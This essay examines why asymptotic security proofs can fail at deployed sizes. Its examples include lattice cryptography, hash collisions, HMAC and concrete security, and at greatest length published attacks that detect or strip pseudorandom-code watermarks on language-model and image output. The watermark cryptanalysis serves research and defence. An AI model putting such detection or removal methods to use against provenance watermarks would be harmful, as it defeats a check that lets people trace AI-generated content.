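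Lattices are a more serious case. The reductions by Ajtai and Regev don't use the exponential time hypothesis, but somebody has already used its refutation to attack lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) mentions recent attacks of this kind. The attacks run on ordinary computers in slightly subexponential time and apply to structured lattices, which have extra algebraic symmetry that makes encryption more efficient. They are separate from the quantum attack on module lattices that Anthropic reported in November 2026.

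The group doesn't claim that these attacks threaten any system in use. It reports that Anthropic's search found no better attack on mainstream systems that use unstructured lattices, with or without a quantum computer, and that some of the results strengthen the theory behind them. This is better evidence than the absence of a published attack, because someone with strong tools looked for one and reported the result. The group asks AI companies to routinely publish failed attempts like this, including which systems they attacked and how much effort they spent on each. It also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematical problems, and designing systems so that engineers can quickly replace a scheme if its assumption fails.

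## From an asymptotic bound to one deployed model

An asymptotic bound may give no protection at the size deployed, even if its assumption is true. Suppose a designer proves that every attack on a defence takes at least $2^{n/100}$ steps. At $n = 10{,}000$ the bound is about $10^{30}$ steps. At $n = 1{,}000$ it is 1,024 steps, which a computer doing a billion steps a second finishes in about a microsecond. Such a bound is usually written as $2^{\Omega(n)}$, which allows any positive constant in the exponent and so would also cover $2^{n/1{,}000{,}000}$.

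The bound may also apply only to sizes larger than any real model, since it only has to hold "for all sufficiently large $n$". Suppose an attack takes $n^2$ steps up to $n = 10^9$ and $2^n$ steps beyond that. Its running time is $\Omega(2^n)$, but it breaks a defence with $n = 10^6$ in $10^{12}$ steps, or about 17 minutes at $10^9$ steps per second. An attacker's algorithm can also have a threshold below which it offers no speedup. Szeider found that one 3-SAT algorithm is plain exhaustive search below $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses.

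Asymptotic bounds on probabilities have the same problem. Cryptographers call a probability negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every fixed $c$. By this definition $2^{-n/100}$ is negligible, but at $n = 1{,}000$ it is about one in a thousand.

### Which quantity grows

In a claim about an AI defence, $n$ might be the length of the input, the number of neurons, the number of training examples or the length of a secret key. A bound that grows with $n$ is useful to a defender who can increase $n$ using few extra resources, provided the attacker can't bypass the increase. Key length often meets both conditions. Doubling the length of a cipher's key squares the number of possible keys and usually makes encryption only somewhat slower.

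Input length often fails the second condition. A language model that accepts 100,000 tokens has an enormous number of possible prompts, but if some 20-token prompt defeats its safeguards, the attacker doesn't need to search the longer ones.

A bound in the number of neurons describes a family that includes networks of every size. A released network is at most one member of that family. The developer's next network may be larger, but it comes from a new training run and may not belong to the family in the proof.

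### A program that prints the attack

For one fixed model, $n$ has a single value and does not go to infinity. A more basic difficulty is that if some string defeats the model's safeguards, a program that prints that string is a successful attack and runs almost instantly. The statement "no fast attack on this model exists" is therefore false if any such string exists, although it can still be true that nobody knows a fast attack.

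Cryptographers have the same difficulty with hash functions, which turn a string of any length into a short fingerprint of fixed length. A good hash function should be collision resistant, meaning that nobody can find two strings with the same fingerprint. SHA-1, an American standard, produces 160-bit fingerprints. There are more strings of up to 160 bits than fingerprints, so at least two strings must share one. Rogaway (2006), in *Formalizing Human Ignorance*, points out that a short, fast program that prints a collision therefore exists for any such function, although we may be unable to write it down. In 2017 researchers published a collision for SHA-1, so anyone can now write that program. *A footnote on collision-resistance* explains that calling SHA-512, a longer relative, "collision resistant" means only that, as far as anyone can tell, no human being knows such a program for it.

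The traditional solution is to define a large family of functions and pick one at random, using a public key. A program with one collision written into it will then probably fail, because it was fixed before the draw. The bound for the secret trigger also depends on a random draw, because once somebody has chosen the trigger, some program submits it as its first guess.

Rogaway objects that this doesn't describe SHA-1. The standards agency NIST never indicated that it had drawn the function at random, and attackers want a collision in that particular function. The same objection applies if a proof about models drawn at random is used to support a claim about a single released model.

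Rogaway's remedy is for the theorem to give an explicit procedure that turns an attack on the system into a collision. The usual theorem states only that if a fast attack on the system exists, then a fast method of finding collisions exists. For a fixed hash function this is true but useless, because such a method always exists. With the explicit procedure, anyone who knows an attack can find a collision, so if nobody knows how to find collisions, nobody knows how to break the system. A stronger version requires only the ability to run the attack, which might be sealed inside a device that nobody can open.

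One of Rogaway's examples is a system that signs the fingerprint of a message instead of the message itself. Suppose somebody forges a signature on a message the owner never signed. If its fingerprint matches that of a message the owner did sign, the two messages are a collision. If it doesn't, the forger has produced a valid signature on a new fingerprint, which breaks the underlying signature scheme. Comparing fingerprints is enough to tell which has happened.

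A designer could make a similar claim about one AI model. Suppose the model misbehaves only when the prompt contains the two prime factors of a published 2,048-bit number. Anyone who finds a trigger has factored that number. A program that prints the factors exists, which is consistent with the claim. The evidence for the claim is that people have tried to factor such numbers and failed. Few real defences come with such a direct reduction.

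### When a proof uses advice that nobody has

A reduction can depend on information that exists but that nobody can find. Koblitz and Menezes describe a damaging example involving HMAC, a widely used message authentication code. Such a code attaches a short tag to a message, and only someone with the secret key should be able to produce a valid tag.

In 2006 Bellare proved that the tags from a close relative of HMAC look random if the code's main component, a function that mixes a key with one block of the message, also looks random to anyone without the key. To calculate a security level, Bellare assumed that the best general attack on this component was to guess the key. For messages of up to $2^{20}$ blocks, this gave security up to about $2^{44}$ queries with the hash function MD5 and $2^{60}$ with SHA-1.

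But the reduction uses a pair of messages that maximises a certain probability, and nobody knows how to find this pair. So the theorem applies only if the component resists attackers who are given such information without having to compute it, and such attackers can do much better than guessing the key. For example, some block makes the fifth bit of the output 1 under more keys than any other block does. An attacker who knew that block could request the function's output on it and use the fifth bit to judge whether the function was random.

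When Koblitz and Menezes repeated the calculation with attacks of this sort, the guarantee fell to at most $2^{22}$ queries for MD5 and $2^{30}$ for SHA-1. At a million queries a second, the MD5 guarantee would last four seconds instead of about 200 days. Their result reduces what the theorem guarantees, but it is not an attack on HMAC.

Many theorists prefer to allow attackers free advice, since a scheme that resists such attackers also resists ordinary ones. Koblitz and Menezes reply that this also makes the theorem's assumption stronger, and that the failure of ordinary attacks is little evidence for the stronger assumption. They are right for anyone who wants a number from the theorem, because the calculation has to use the same kind of attacker in the assumption as in the proof.

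### The lattice attack of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks the mathematical problem behind two American encryption standards. The algorithm is far slower than earlier methods at the sizes in use, though it becomes far faster as one size parameter grows.

The standards are ML-KEM, which two computers use to agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both use module lattices, which have a repeating pattern that unstructured lattices lack. Each point consists of $k$ blocks of $n$ numbers, where $k$ is the rank and $n$ the degree. If you shift every number in each block one place to the right and flip the sign of the number that wraps round to the front, you get another point of the lattice. With $n = 4$, for example, the block (3, 1, 0, 2) becomes (−2, 3, 1, 0). Software can therefore store one block and generate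 the others from it, which keeps keys small.

According to CIRG, the Cryptography Incident Review Group that assessed the result, the running time is

$$n^{\mathrm{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

leaving out some smaller factors. Here $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ stands for some polynomial in the rank. If $k$ stays fixed, the time is quasi-polynomial in $n$, which means that it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential.

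Both standards have $n = 256$. If we set every constant to 1, including $\mathrm{poly}(k)$, and use base-2 logarithms, then $\log n$ is 8 and the formula gives $256^8$, or $2^{64}$, steps. Asymptotic notation doesn't specify the base of the logarithm, and natural logarithms would give about $2^{44}$, roughly 800,000 times smaller. Either figure would be alarming, because the smallest version of ML-DSA is meant to withstand about $2^{128}$ steps.

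The actual computation required is much greater. CIRG estimated in detail that even $2^{1000}$ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44, under assumptions that favour the attacker. Ferry (2026), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography After Anthropic and the NSA*, reports that a single step needs about $2^{840}$ copies of a quantum state, while the observable universe contains roughly $2^{266}$ atoms.

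The formula is consistent with both figures because $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ multiplies the exponent. ML-KEM-512 has rank $k = 2$, so if $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ were $k^4$, it would equal 16 and the formula would give $2^{64 \times 16} = 2^{1024}$. The choice of $k^4$ is only an illustration, but it shows that a factor that looks minor can determine whether an attack is practical or impossible.

The next table keeps the 16 and compares the result with a hypothetical older attack that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps, or $2^{128}$ at $n = 256$. The rank stays at 2 throughout.

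| Degree *n* | New attack, if poly(*k*) = 16 | Older attack, if it takes 2<sup>*n*/2</sup> |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2<sup>1024</sup> | 2<sup>128</sup> |
| 512 | 2<sup>1296</sup> | 2<sup>256</sup> |
| 1,024 | 2<sup>1600</sup> | 2<sup>512</sup> |
| 4,096 | 2<sup>2304</sup> | 2<sup>2048</sup> |
| 8,192 | 2<sup>2704</sup> | 2<sup>4096</sup> |

With these numbers, the new attack becomes the faster one at a degree of about 4,800, where both would still take around $2^{2400}$ steps.

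The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep $n = 256$ and raise the rank $k$ instead. ML-KEM, for example, uses ranks 2, 3 and 4. Raising the rank also makes the new attack much slower. If $\mathrm{poly}(k)$ were $k^4$, the attack would take $2^{1024}$ steps at rank 2 and $2^{16384}$ at rank 4. The speed-up therefore applies to larger systems that these two standards don't include.

A third NIST design, the signature scheme FN-DSA, does increase the degree $n$, from 512 to 1,024 in its stronger version. Doubling $n$ raises the exponent by only about 23 per cent under the formula with $k$ fixed, but would double the exponent of an attack that takes $2^{n/2}$ steps. Ryan (2026) concludes in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the result doesn't break FN-DSA either, but recommends reassessing the key strengths of all three designs.

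### Harmless today, but a warning

The attack changes nothing for keys in use now. It needs a large quantum computer, which nobody has, and an attacker who had one would do better to use the older methods. Ryan advises organisations that use the standards to do nothing for the moment, because they are more likely to expose data through a mistake in a hurried change. CIRG recommends continuing the move to the new standards, because a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the systems they replace. NIST (2026) announced on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to adopt them faster.

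The result is still bad news for the theory behind the standards. As Ryan explains, the best practical attacks ignore the extra structure in module lattices, so for these attacks module lattices are as hard as unstructured ones. The new algorithm exploits that structure and gains enormously for very large $n$, however large its constants are.

Earlier on the day the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that the structured problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and warned that constants often improve. The conclusion about hardness is right for a fixed rank and a growing degree. After the paper appeared, Aaronson added the qualification that the cost is also exponential in a polynomial of the rank, so the effect on encryption may depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that part (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*).

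Making the attack a million times faster would lower $2^{1000}$ only to about $2^{980}$. To reach $2^{128}$, researchers would have to cut the exponent to about an eighth, which probably requires a new idea. CIRG expects improvements in the near future but leaves open whether they will ever threaten real systems.

How much the warning matters depends on how long a secret has to last. Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, notes that somebody can record encrypted data today and decrypt it a decade later. ML-KEM already protects about 70 per cent of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually together with an older method that keeps the data safe from today's computers. Only the present difficulty of the attack counts for a message that matters for a week, but medical records also face the chance that the attack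 improves within 30 years.

According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Anthropic reported that its "long-term confidence" in the two standards had fallen, though it still ranks them among the strongest available. CIRG advises organisations to choose the highest security level each application can support, and wants standards bodies to approve more systems of different designs, including less efficient ones. NIST has already chosen a backup, HQC, that is based on different mathematics. These precautions take little effort compared with replacing a broken standard in a hurry, and they make sense even if the attack never improves.

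### Claims with numbers

The standard way to avoid hidden constants is to leave out the asymptotics. Bellare and Rogaway (1996), in *The Exact Security of Digital Signatures*, and in related papers, developed what cryptographers now call concrete security. A concrete claim has this form:

> Every attacker who runs for at most *t* steps and makes at most *q* queries succeeds with probability at most *e*.

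Each of the three letters stands for a number, or for a formula that gives a number once the designer has chosen the sizes. Security is a matter of degree, so one scheme can be more secure than another, and each user decides which values are good enough.

In *Practice-Oriented Provable-Security*, Bellare (1999) explains that practitioners need to know how much computation a scheme withstands and how long its keys should be. He accepts that theorists' proofs already contain these numbers, but argues that leaving them there hides the value of improving a reduction. With a loose reduction, users need longer keys for the same guarantee, which makes the system slower.

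Bellare's example is the CBC MAC, a message authentication code that runs a message through a cipher one block at a time. Suppose the cipher's blocks are $l$ bits long, each message has at most $b$ blocks, and the attacker has seen $q$ messages with valid tags. The chance of forging a tag for a new message is then at most

$$\varepsilon + \frac{3q^2b^2 + 1}{2^l},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance of telling the cipher from a random function in slightly more time than the attacker has. The second term comes from the way the code uses the cipher, and it would remain even if the cipher were perfect.

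With 64-bit blocks and messages of 16 blocks, the second term is about one in 24,000 after a million messages and 42 per cent after 100 million. After about 155 million it exceeds 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees anything. With 128-bit blocks, the term is about $2 \times 10^{-24}$ after a million messages. A user can calculate from the formula when to change the key.

A known attack breaks the code after about $2^{l/2}$ messages, or 4.3 billion for 64-bit blocks. So the code first fails somewhere between 155 million and 4.3 billion messages, a 28-fold range. An asymptotic theorem would not have shown how narrow this range is.

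### Converting a claim about a classifier

The defence by Garg and colleagues attaches a digital signature to every input. If the signature scheme is secure, a polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible chance of getting an altered input past the check. This claim is asymptotic, but we can make it concrete for a simple version that checks every signature with one public key.

The first step is to define what the attacker has, what they can do and when they win. In this example, the attacker has the classifier's weights and the public key but not the secret signing key. They can see up to $2^{30}$ signed inputs, submit up to $2^{40}$ altered ones and run for up to $2^{80}$ steps in total. They win if the classifier accepts an input that the owner never signed.

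The reduction turns this attacker into a forger. The forger runs the attacker, passes it the signed inputs, and checks the signature on everything the attacker submits. The first valid signature on an input the signer never signed is a forgery, so the forger succeeds whenever the attacker does.

The forger needs a little more time than the attacker. If running the classifier takes $2^{30}$ steps and checking a signature takes $2^{20}$, handling $2^{40}$ submissions adds just over $2^{70}$ steps, or about 0.1 per cent of the attacker's running time.

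The last ingredient is a numerical assumption about the signature scheme. Suppose the best known attack takes $2^{128}$ steps, and we assume that a forger who runs for $t$ steps succeeds with probability at most $t/2^{128}$. For $2^{80}$ steps, this is $2^{-48}$. The claim becomes:

The bound covers an attacker who has the weights, runs for at most 2<sup>80</sup> steps, sees at most 2<sup>30</sup> signed inputs and submits at most 2<sup>40</sup> altered ones. If the assumption about forgers holds, the probability that any of the altered inputs is accepted is at most about 2<sup>−48</sup>, or one in 280 trillion.

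The probability includes the owner's random choice of key. If the key were fixed, a program that prints a valid forgery for that key would be a counterexample.

Unlike the asymptotic claim, the concrete bound changes with the circumstances. If a million devices each have their own key and the attacker may target any of them, a simple argument multiplies the bound by a million, to about one in 280 million. If someone finds a forgery attack that takes $2^{95}$ steps, as happened to the signature scheme MQDSS, the same assumption with 95 in place of 128 gives one in 33,000 for a single device.

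Stating the claim concretely also reveals attacks it doesn't cover. An attacker can resubmit a signed input that the classifier already gets wrong, or alter an object before the owner photographs it and signs the image. A classifier that mislabels 2 per cent of ordinary inputs will still mislabel them when they are signed.

This conversion was easy because the reduction is tight and we can estimate the resources each step requires. Głuch and Urbanke's query bounds give only an order of growth, so someone would have to extract the constants from the proofs before a developer could apply the bounds to a particular classifier. Until then, the developer can report the resources the best known attack requires at the deployed model's size, as long as nobody presents that figure as a lower bound.

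## A worked case: watermarks said to be undetectable

OpenAI, Google and other companies have promised to watermark their models' output by hiding a pattern in it that software can later recognise. In *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, Christ and Gunn (2024) proved, under stated assumptions, that such a watermark can be undetectable, meaning that nobody without a secret key can tell marked from unmarked output in polynomial time. Other researchers have since run the scheme on real models and attacked it, so we can compare the theorem with experimental results.

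### How the mark works

A language model uses random numbers to choose its words. Suppose, for simplicity, that it writes in bits and that the next bit should be 1 with probability 0.3. The watermark uses one bit of a string called the seed. If the seed bit is 0, the model outputs 0, and if it is 1, the model outputs 1 with probability 0.6. When seed bits are 0 or 1 equally often, the output is still 1 with probability 0.3, but it now matches the seed bit 80 per cent of the time, which makes the text a noisy copy of the seed.

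Christ and Gunn replace the random seed with a codeword from a pseudorandom error-correcting code. Codewords look random to everyone except the holder of a secret key, who can recognise one even if many of its bits are wrong.

In the main construction, the secret key is a long list of parity checks. Each check is a set of $t$ positions at which the codeword, before any errors, has an even number of 1s. The encoder has a table of bits, $G$, with $n$ rows and $g$ columns. Adding up a random selection of columns (with $1 + 1 = 0$) gives a string of $n$ bits that passes every check. The encoder then flips some bits at random and adds a fixed string, which anyone with the encoding key can subtract.

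To look for the mark, the key holder counts how many checks pass. About half pass in unrelated text. If a fraction $\eta$ of a codeword's bits are wrong, each check passes with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^t.$$

With 10 per cent of the bits wrong, a check on three positions holds 76 per cent of the time, and a check on 14 holds 52 per cent of the time. Longer checks are harder for an attacker to guess, but they give the key holder a weaker signal. Codes in which each check involves few positions are called low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes.

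### The claim, slot by slot

Security is defined by a game in which the attacker receives the encoding key and can request as many strings as they have time for. The strings are either all fresh codewords or all fresh random strings, and the attacker must decide which. The theorem is that every polynomial-time attacker has only a negligible advantage over guessing. The guarantee extends to text because anyone who could tell marked text from unmarked could win the game by running the embedding procedure on the strings and testing the resulting text.

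The proof assumes that learning parity with noise is hard. This problem is a binary version of learning with errors. Each equation gives the parity (odd or even) of the sum of a random selection of secret bits, and some of the answers are wrong. If $G$ looks random, the assumption implies that the codewords look random too, even to someone who has $G$.

The remaining step is to show that $G$ looks random despite the hidden checks. Christ and Gunn offer two ways to do this. One is to assume that a problem called planted XOR is hard, which means roughly that nobody can quickly detect a sparse check hidden in a random table. The other is to limit $G$'s number of columns, $g$, to about $\log^2 n$, which makes $G$ almost perfectly random without any assumption. But the parity problem then has only $g$ secret bits, so it must withstand attackers who take $2^{O(\sqrt{g})}$ steps, not just a polynomial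 number in $g$.

An early version of the paper assumed that planted XOR was hard for a range of sizes where it is not. An anonymous reviewer noticed, and Christ and Gunn repaired the proof by choosing smaller tables.

| Slot | What the theorem fixes | What it leaves to the implementer |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Anyone without the secret key who runs in polynomial time | How many steps a real attacker can afford |
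| Access | The encoding key and polynomially many outputs | Whether to publish the encoding key, and how many outputs share a key |
| Winning condition | More than a negligible advantage over guessing | How large an advantage is acceptable |
| Search space | Sets of *t* positions out of *n*, with *t* proportional to log *n* | The values of *t* and *n* |
| Cost | Computing time | Any number of steps |
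| Assumption | Learning parity with noise, in one of two versions, with or without planted XOR | Evidence for it at the chosen size, and a key generator that matches the proof |
| Growing parameter | The codeword length *n* | How long the output can be |

The implementer can't choose these values freely. The key holder can recognise the mark only if the signal from the checks stands out from chance, which for $r$ checks requires

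$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 2\eta)^t > r^{-1/4}.$$

With 130,000 checks and 20 per cent of the bits wrong, $t$ can be at most 4. Christ and Gunn made a slip in solving this inequality for $t$, and their formula allows 6. Both bounds grow in proportion to $\log r$, so the slip doesn't affect the theorem, but an implementer who used their formula would get a watermark that the key holder can't reliably read.

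The share of wrong bits depends largely on the text. If the model is 99 per cent sure of the next bit, the output matches the seed only 51 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore guarantees that the key holder can find the mark only if the text has enough entropy, a measure of how unpredictable each choice is. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, point out that if each token is written as a string of bits, the entropy required per token grows with the length of that string. Realistic text has only about one bit of entropy per word, according to Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*. Mazor and colleagues designed a scheme that works if a constant fraction of the tokens have one bit of entropy each, but "a constant fraction" again doesn't specify a number.

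### Detecting the mark at realistic sizes

In December 2025, Wang, Wang and colleagues supplied the missing numbers in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. For text, they took an output of 4,096 tokens with 32 bits per token, which gives $n = 2^{17}$, or 131,072. They also examined an image-generator version that Gunn had built with two other researchers. In that version, the codeword sets the signs of the 16,384 random numbers the generator starts from, and most of the designers' experiments used $t = 3$. As in the theorem, the attacker has the encoding key but not the secret key.

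Each secret check corresponds to $t$ rows of $G$ that add up to zero. With $t = 3$ and $n = 2^{17}$, an attacker can find a check without trying all of the roughly 375 trillion sets of three rows. The attacker splits the rows of $G$ in half, lists sums of two rows from one half and single rows from the other, sorts both lists, and looks for matching entries. The key contains about 130,000 checks, and the attacker needs only one to start testing outputs, so two lists of about 54,000 entries each are enough to find one on average. Each entry has 48 bits, so building a list takes about 2.6 million bit operations, or $2^{21.3}$.

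A second attack exploits the way the programs generate keys. They start with a small set of random rows and make every other row by adding $t - 1$ earlier ones. In the text version, with $t = 3$, the 1,311 starting rows give only about 860,000 possible sums for 130,000 new rows, so some rows are almost certainly identical. The codeword's bits at the positions of two identical rows are equal except for errors, so the attacker only has to check whether they agree unusually often. This takes about $2^{22.6}$ operations.

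Wang and colleagues estimate that detection takes $2^{22}$ operations, or about 4.2 million. A computer that does a billion operations a second would need about four milliseconds. The estimate leaves out the time needed to collect outputs and the overheads of a real program. Wang and colleagues' published software takes about three minutes of processor time to run both attacks on texts marked with ten different keys, or 18 seconds per key.

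The next table gives their estimates for the first attack, converted to time at a billion operations a second.

| Positions per check | Text, 131,072 bits | Images, 16,384 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2<sup>21</sup> (3 milliseconds) | 2<sup>22</sup> (4 milliseconds) |
| 4 | 2<sup>29</sup> (0.6 seconds) | 2<sup>28</sup> (0.3 seconds) |
| 7 | 2<sup>52</sup> (39 days) | 2<sup>45</sup> (11 hours) |
| 14 | 2<sup>100</sup> (40 trillion years) | Not estimated |

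The image scheme sets its security level equal to the number of possible checks, which is about $2^{39}$ for $t = 3$. This repeats the mistake of treating the size of a search space as the amount of computation an attack needs.

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on text from a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters. They generated 16 texts of 1,024 tokens with each of 128 keys, and as many unmarked texts. With $t = 3$, the first attack found at least one secret check for every key. It then detected the mark in 61 per cent of cases with no false alarms, and the second attack detected it every time. The first attack's detection rate probably understates its effectiveness. Generating the text had raised the share of wrong bits from 10 to 20 per cent. At that error rate, a genuine check passes about 61 per cent of the time, just above the attack's threshold of 60 per cent. With more texts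 per key, the attacker could have used a lower threshold.

The DeepSeek test is weak evidence about watermarks that anyone would deploy, because the text was nearly unreadable. When the model picked its tokens with an ordinary degree of randomness, even the key holder couldn't find the mark. At a more random setting, the key holder found it in 60 per cent of outputs, but the model mixed several languages. The attacks used an even more random setting.

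The images had no such problem. With $t = 3$ on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two attacks detected 93 and 96 per cent of marks, with no false alarms. The attacker has to run a generator backwards to read the codeword from an image, but it doesn't have to be the one that made the image. The first attack still detected 95 per cent of marks when it used Stable Diffusion 2.0 and a lower threshold.

### Why longer checks are not enough

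Raising $t$ to 14 makes the first attack infeasible, but Wang and colleagues conclude that limits on output length still keep such schemes below 128-bit security, the level at which every attack takes at least $2^{128}$ steps. They estimate that no value of $t$ would reach that level even with codewords of $2^{24}$ bits. The longest outputs they consider have 32,768 tokens, or about $2^{20}$ bits.

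This finding rests mainly on an attack meant to remove the mark, but the attack's first step also reveals the mark because it solves the parity problem directly. The attacker picks $g$ positions in a codeword, hopes that none of those bits is wrong, and solves for the $g$ random bits that the encoder used. With $t = 14$ and $n = 2^{17}$, $g$ is 202, and the key holder can read the mark only if at most 7.4 per cent of the bits are wrong. At that error rate, all 202 positions are correct about once in 5.5 million tries. Wang and colleagues allow $n^3$ steps for each try, for a total of about $2^{73}$ steps.

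That allowance looks far too generous to the defender. Solving for 202 unknown bits takes roughly $202^3$, or $2^{23}$, steps, and checking the answer against a few hundred other positions takes fewer. The total is then about $2^{45}$ steps, which would take half a day on the computer that would need 40 trillion years for the first attack. A longer codeword adds security only slowly, because $g$ grows with $\log n$, not $n$.

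### The theorem survived and the deployment did not

None of these attacks contradicts the corrected theorem, which requires $t$ to grow with $\log n$. Christ and Gunn explained in the original paper that a fixed $t$ can't work because an attacker can try every set of $t$ positions in polynomial time. The image version with $t = 3$ therefore has no proof of undetectability. Its designers suggested $t = 7$ for undetectability, but this increases the time for the first attack to only 11 hours.

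The main evidence of undetectability in the deployed setting was an experiment in which the designers trained an image classifier to spot the mark, and the classifier failed. That result covers one kind of attacker, whereas "undetectable" suggests all of them.

The proof also didn't cover the key generator. Christ and Gunn had described a similar generator in an overview meant to make their argument easier to follow, but the argument requires $t$ to grow there too. The number of columns is another problem, because Christ and Gunn specify $c \log^2 n$ without giving a value for $c$. The image scheme sets $g$ so that $2^g$ equals the number of possible checks. A truly random table of that size would contain about one sparse check by chance, while the watermark's table contains thousands. So the table isn't close to random, and the scheme has to rely on planted XOR being hard at exactly these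 sizes. Using fewer columns would hide the checks better, but an attacker would then have fewer secret bits to solve for.

Wang and colleagues propose a new key generator that picks the checks first and derives $G$ from them, which makes identical rows very unlikely. This generator takes about $n^3$ steps instead of $n^2$. A provider could also keep the encoding key secret, which would stop both detection attacks because they start from $G$. But Christ, Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can recover the image watermark's secret key from marked images alone, by trying all $n^3$ possible checks. For $n = 16{,}384$ that is about $2^{42}$ trials, or 73 minutes at a billion a second.

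### The designers' repair

Christ and Gunn co-wrote that paper, which appeared in the same month as the attacks and offers a replacement. They concede that every earlier pseudorandom code can be detected in quasi-polynomial time, about $n^{\log n}$ steps, because each one hides a pattern involving only about $\log n$ positions.

The new construction starts from Reed–Solomon codes. The encoder picks a random polynomial with $k$ coefficients and evaluates it at $n$ points, using an alphabet of $q$ symbols. It then uses the secret key to shuffle the $n$ positions and relabel the symbols, with a separate relabelling for each position. Finally, it replaces some symbols with random ones. The key holder undoes the shuffling and relabelling, and looks for a polynomial that fits enough of the remaining symbols.

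Undetectability now depends on the *permuted codes conjecture*, which states that polynomially many of these scrambled codewords look random. Christ and colleagues show that the conjecture follows from an assumption cryptographers had already used for private database searches. They also prove that about $\log n$ codewords together are almost perfectly random, and that certain simple kinds of test must fail. They know of attacks on some codes if the encoder leaves out the shuffling, the relabelling or the random errors. But the conjecture is new and comes close to assuming that the scheme itself is secure. Another drawback is that nobody knows how to publish an encoding key for the repaired scheme.

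*Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed–Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (Liu and Sakzad, November 2026) works out how much security the new scheme offers at real sizes. The secret key shuffles and relabels every codeword in the same way, so it does not change the number of positions where two codewords match. Two different polynomials with $k$ coefficients agree at no more than $k - 1$ points, whereas two random strings sometimes agree at more. The attacker therefore compares every pair of responses and counts the matches.

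Random errors blur this difference. If each symbol survives with probability $\rho$ and $n$ is close to $q$, the number of responses the attacker needs is about

$$T \approx \frac{6}{\sqrt{D}}, \qquad D \approx \frac{\rho^{4k}}{2\,k!}.$$

The conjecture sets $k = n^{1/5}$. $T$ then grows faster than any polynomial in $n$, so the attack doesn't refute the conjecture. But for $n = 1{,}024$, $k$ is 4. If half the symbols survive, about 10,600 responses are enough, and comparing all the pairs takes about a minute.

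Liu and Sakzad give the designer the benefit of the largest $k$ that the key holder can still decode efficiently. To make the attacker collect $2^\lambda$ responses, each response then needs roughly

$$B \gtrsim \frac{1}{\kappa}\left[\frac{\lambda}{(\tfrac{1}{2}+a)(1-\eta)^2 L^{2a}}\right]^{1/(1-2a)}$$

tokens. Here $\kappa$ is the number of code bits per token, $L$ is the number of bits per symbol, and $\eta$ is now the share of symbols that later editing corrupts. The number $a$ is $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the average chance that the model's own sampling flips a code bit.

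For GPT-2, an early language model, they measured $\kappa = 3.51$ and $p = 0.151$. With $\lambda = 128$, $L = 9$ and 10 per cent of symbols corrupted, the approximate formula gives a required response length of about 1,050 tokens. Their more exact calculation gives 1,267 tokens, or about 980 words. Doubling $\lambda$ would make the required response about 3.7 times as long.

These figures depend on a setting called the gate. With a gate of 0.2, the watermark uses only binary choices in which the less likely option has a probability of at least 0.2. A higher gate means fewer code bits but also fewer errors. The table assumes 10 per cent corruption.

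| Model | Gate | Responses needed to detect the mark, at 300 words each | Words per response needed for 2<sup>128</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.2 | 2<sup>58</sup> | 976 |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 | 2<sup>105</sup> | 458 |
| GPT-2 | 0.4 | 2<sup>101</sup> | 396 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.2 | 2<sup>32</sup> | 3,493 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 2<sup>53</sup> | 1,170 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.4 | 2<sup>43</sup> | 1,011 |

Without a gate, sampling flips 44.5 per cent of Llama's code bits on average. When the average exceeds about 29 per cent, the key holder can't efficiently decode any useful version of the code, however long the response is.

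The table lists numbers of responses, but security levels are usually measured in computing steps. Comparing all pairs takes about $nT^2/2$ steps, so $2^{58}$ responses require about $2^{122}$ steps. Measured this way, a 300-word GPT-2 response at the lowest gate has close to 128-bit security against this attack. Collecting the responses may limit an attacker more than the computation does, since they must all come from the same key and even $2^{32}$ is over four billion responses. A provider could change the key every million responses, but would then have to try every old key when looking for a mark.

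Liu and Sakzad tested the attack on real GPT-2 and Llama output, but with a code of only 17 symbols. With $k = 2$ or 3, the attack separated marked from unmarked text almost perfectly after 1,000 GPT-2 responses or 500 Llama responses, and in most measurements it took about as much work as predicted. They gave the attacker one advantage by revealing which of the model's choices carried code bits. On the other hand, all the lengths in the table are based on a single method of attack, and a better one would require longer responses.

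## What testing and machine-checked proofs can establish

Testing cannot show that Liu and Sakzad's attack on the repaired watermark is the best one possible. In *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, Herley (2016) starts from this familiar difficulty and works out which security claims anyone can check.

### Why observation cannot show that a system is secure

Herley's first premise is that calling a system secure means claiming that certain bad outcomes will never happen. The second is that people recognise a bad outcome when it occurs. So a single break shows that a system is insecure, but ten years without a break don't show that it is secure, because one could still happen later.

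No observation can refute a claim that a measure is necessary for security, such as "a secure password needs more than eight characters". A critic would have to produce a shorter password that is secure, and no observation shows that any password is secure. Herley used a password of six lowercase letters at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, but supporters of the rule can always reply that somebody will guess it eventually.

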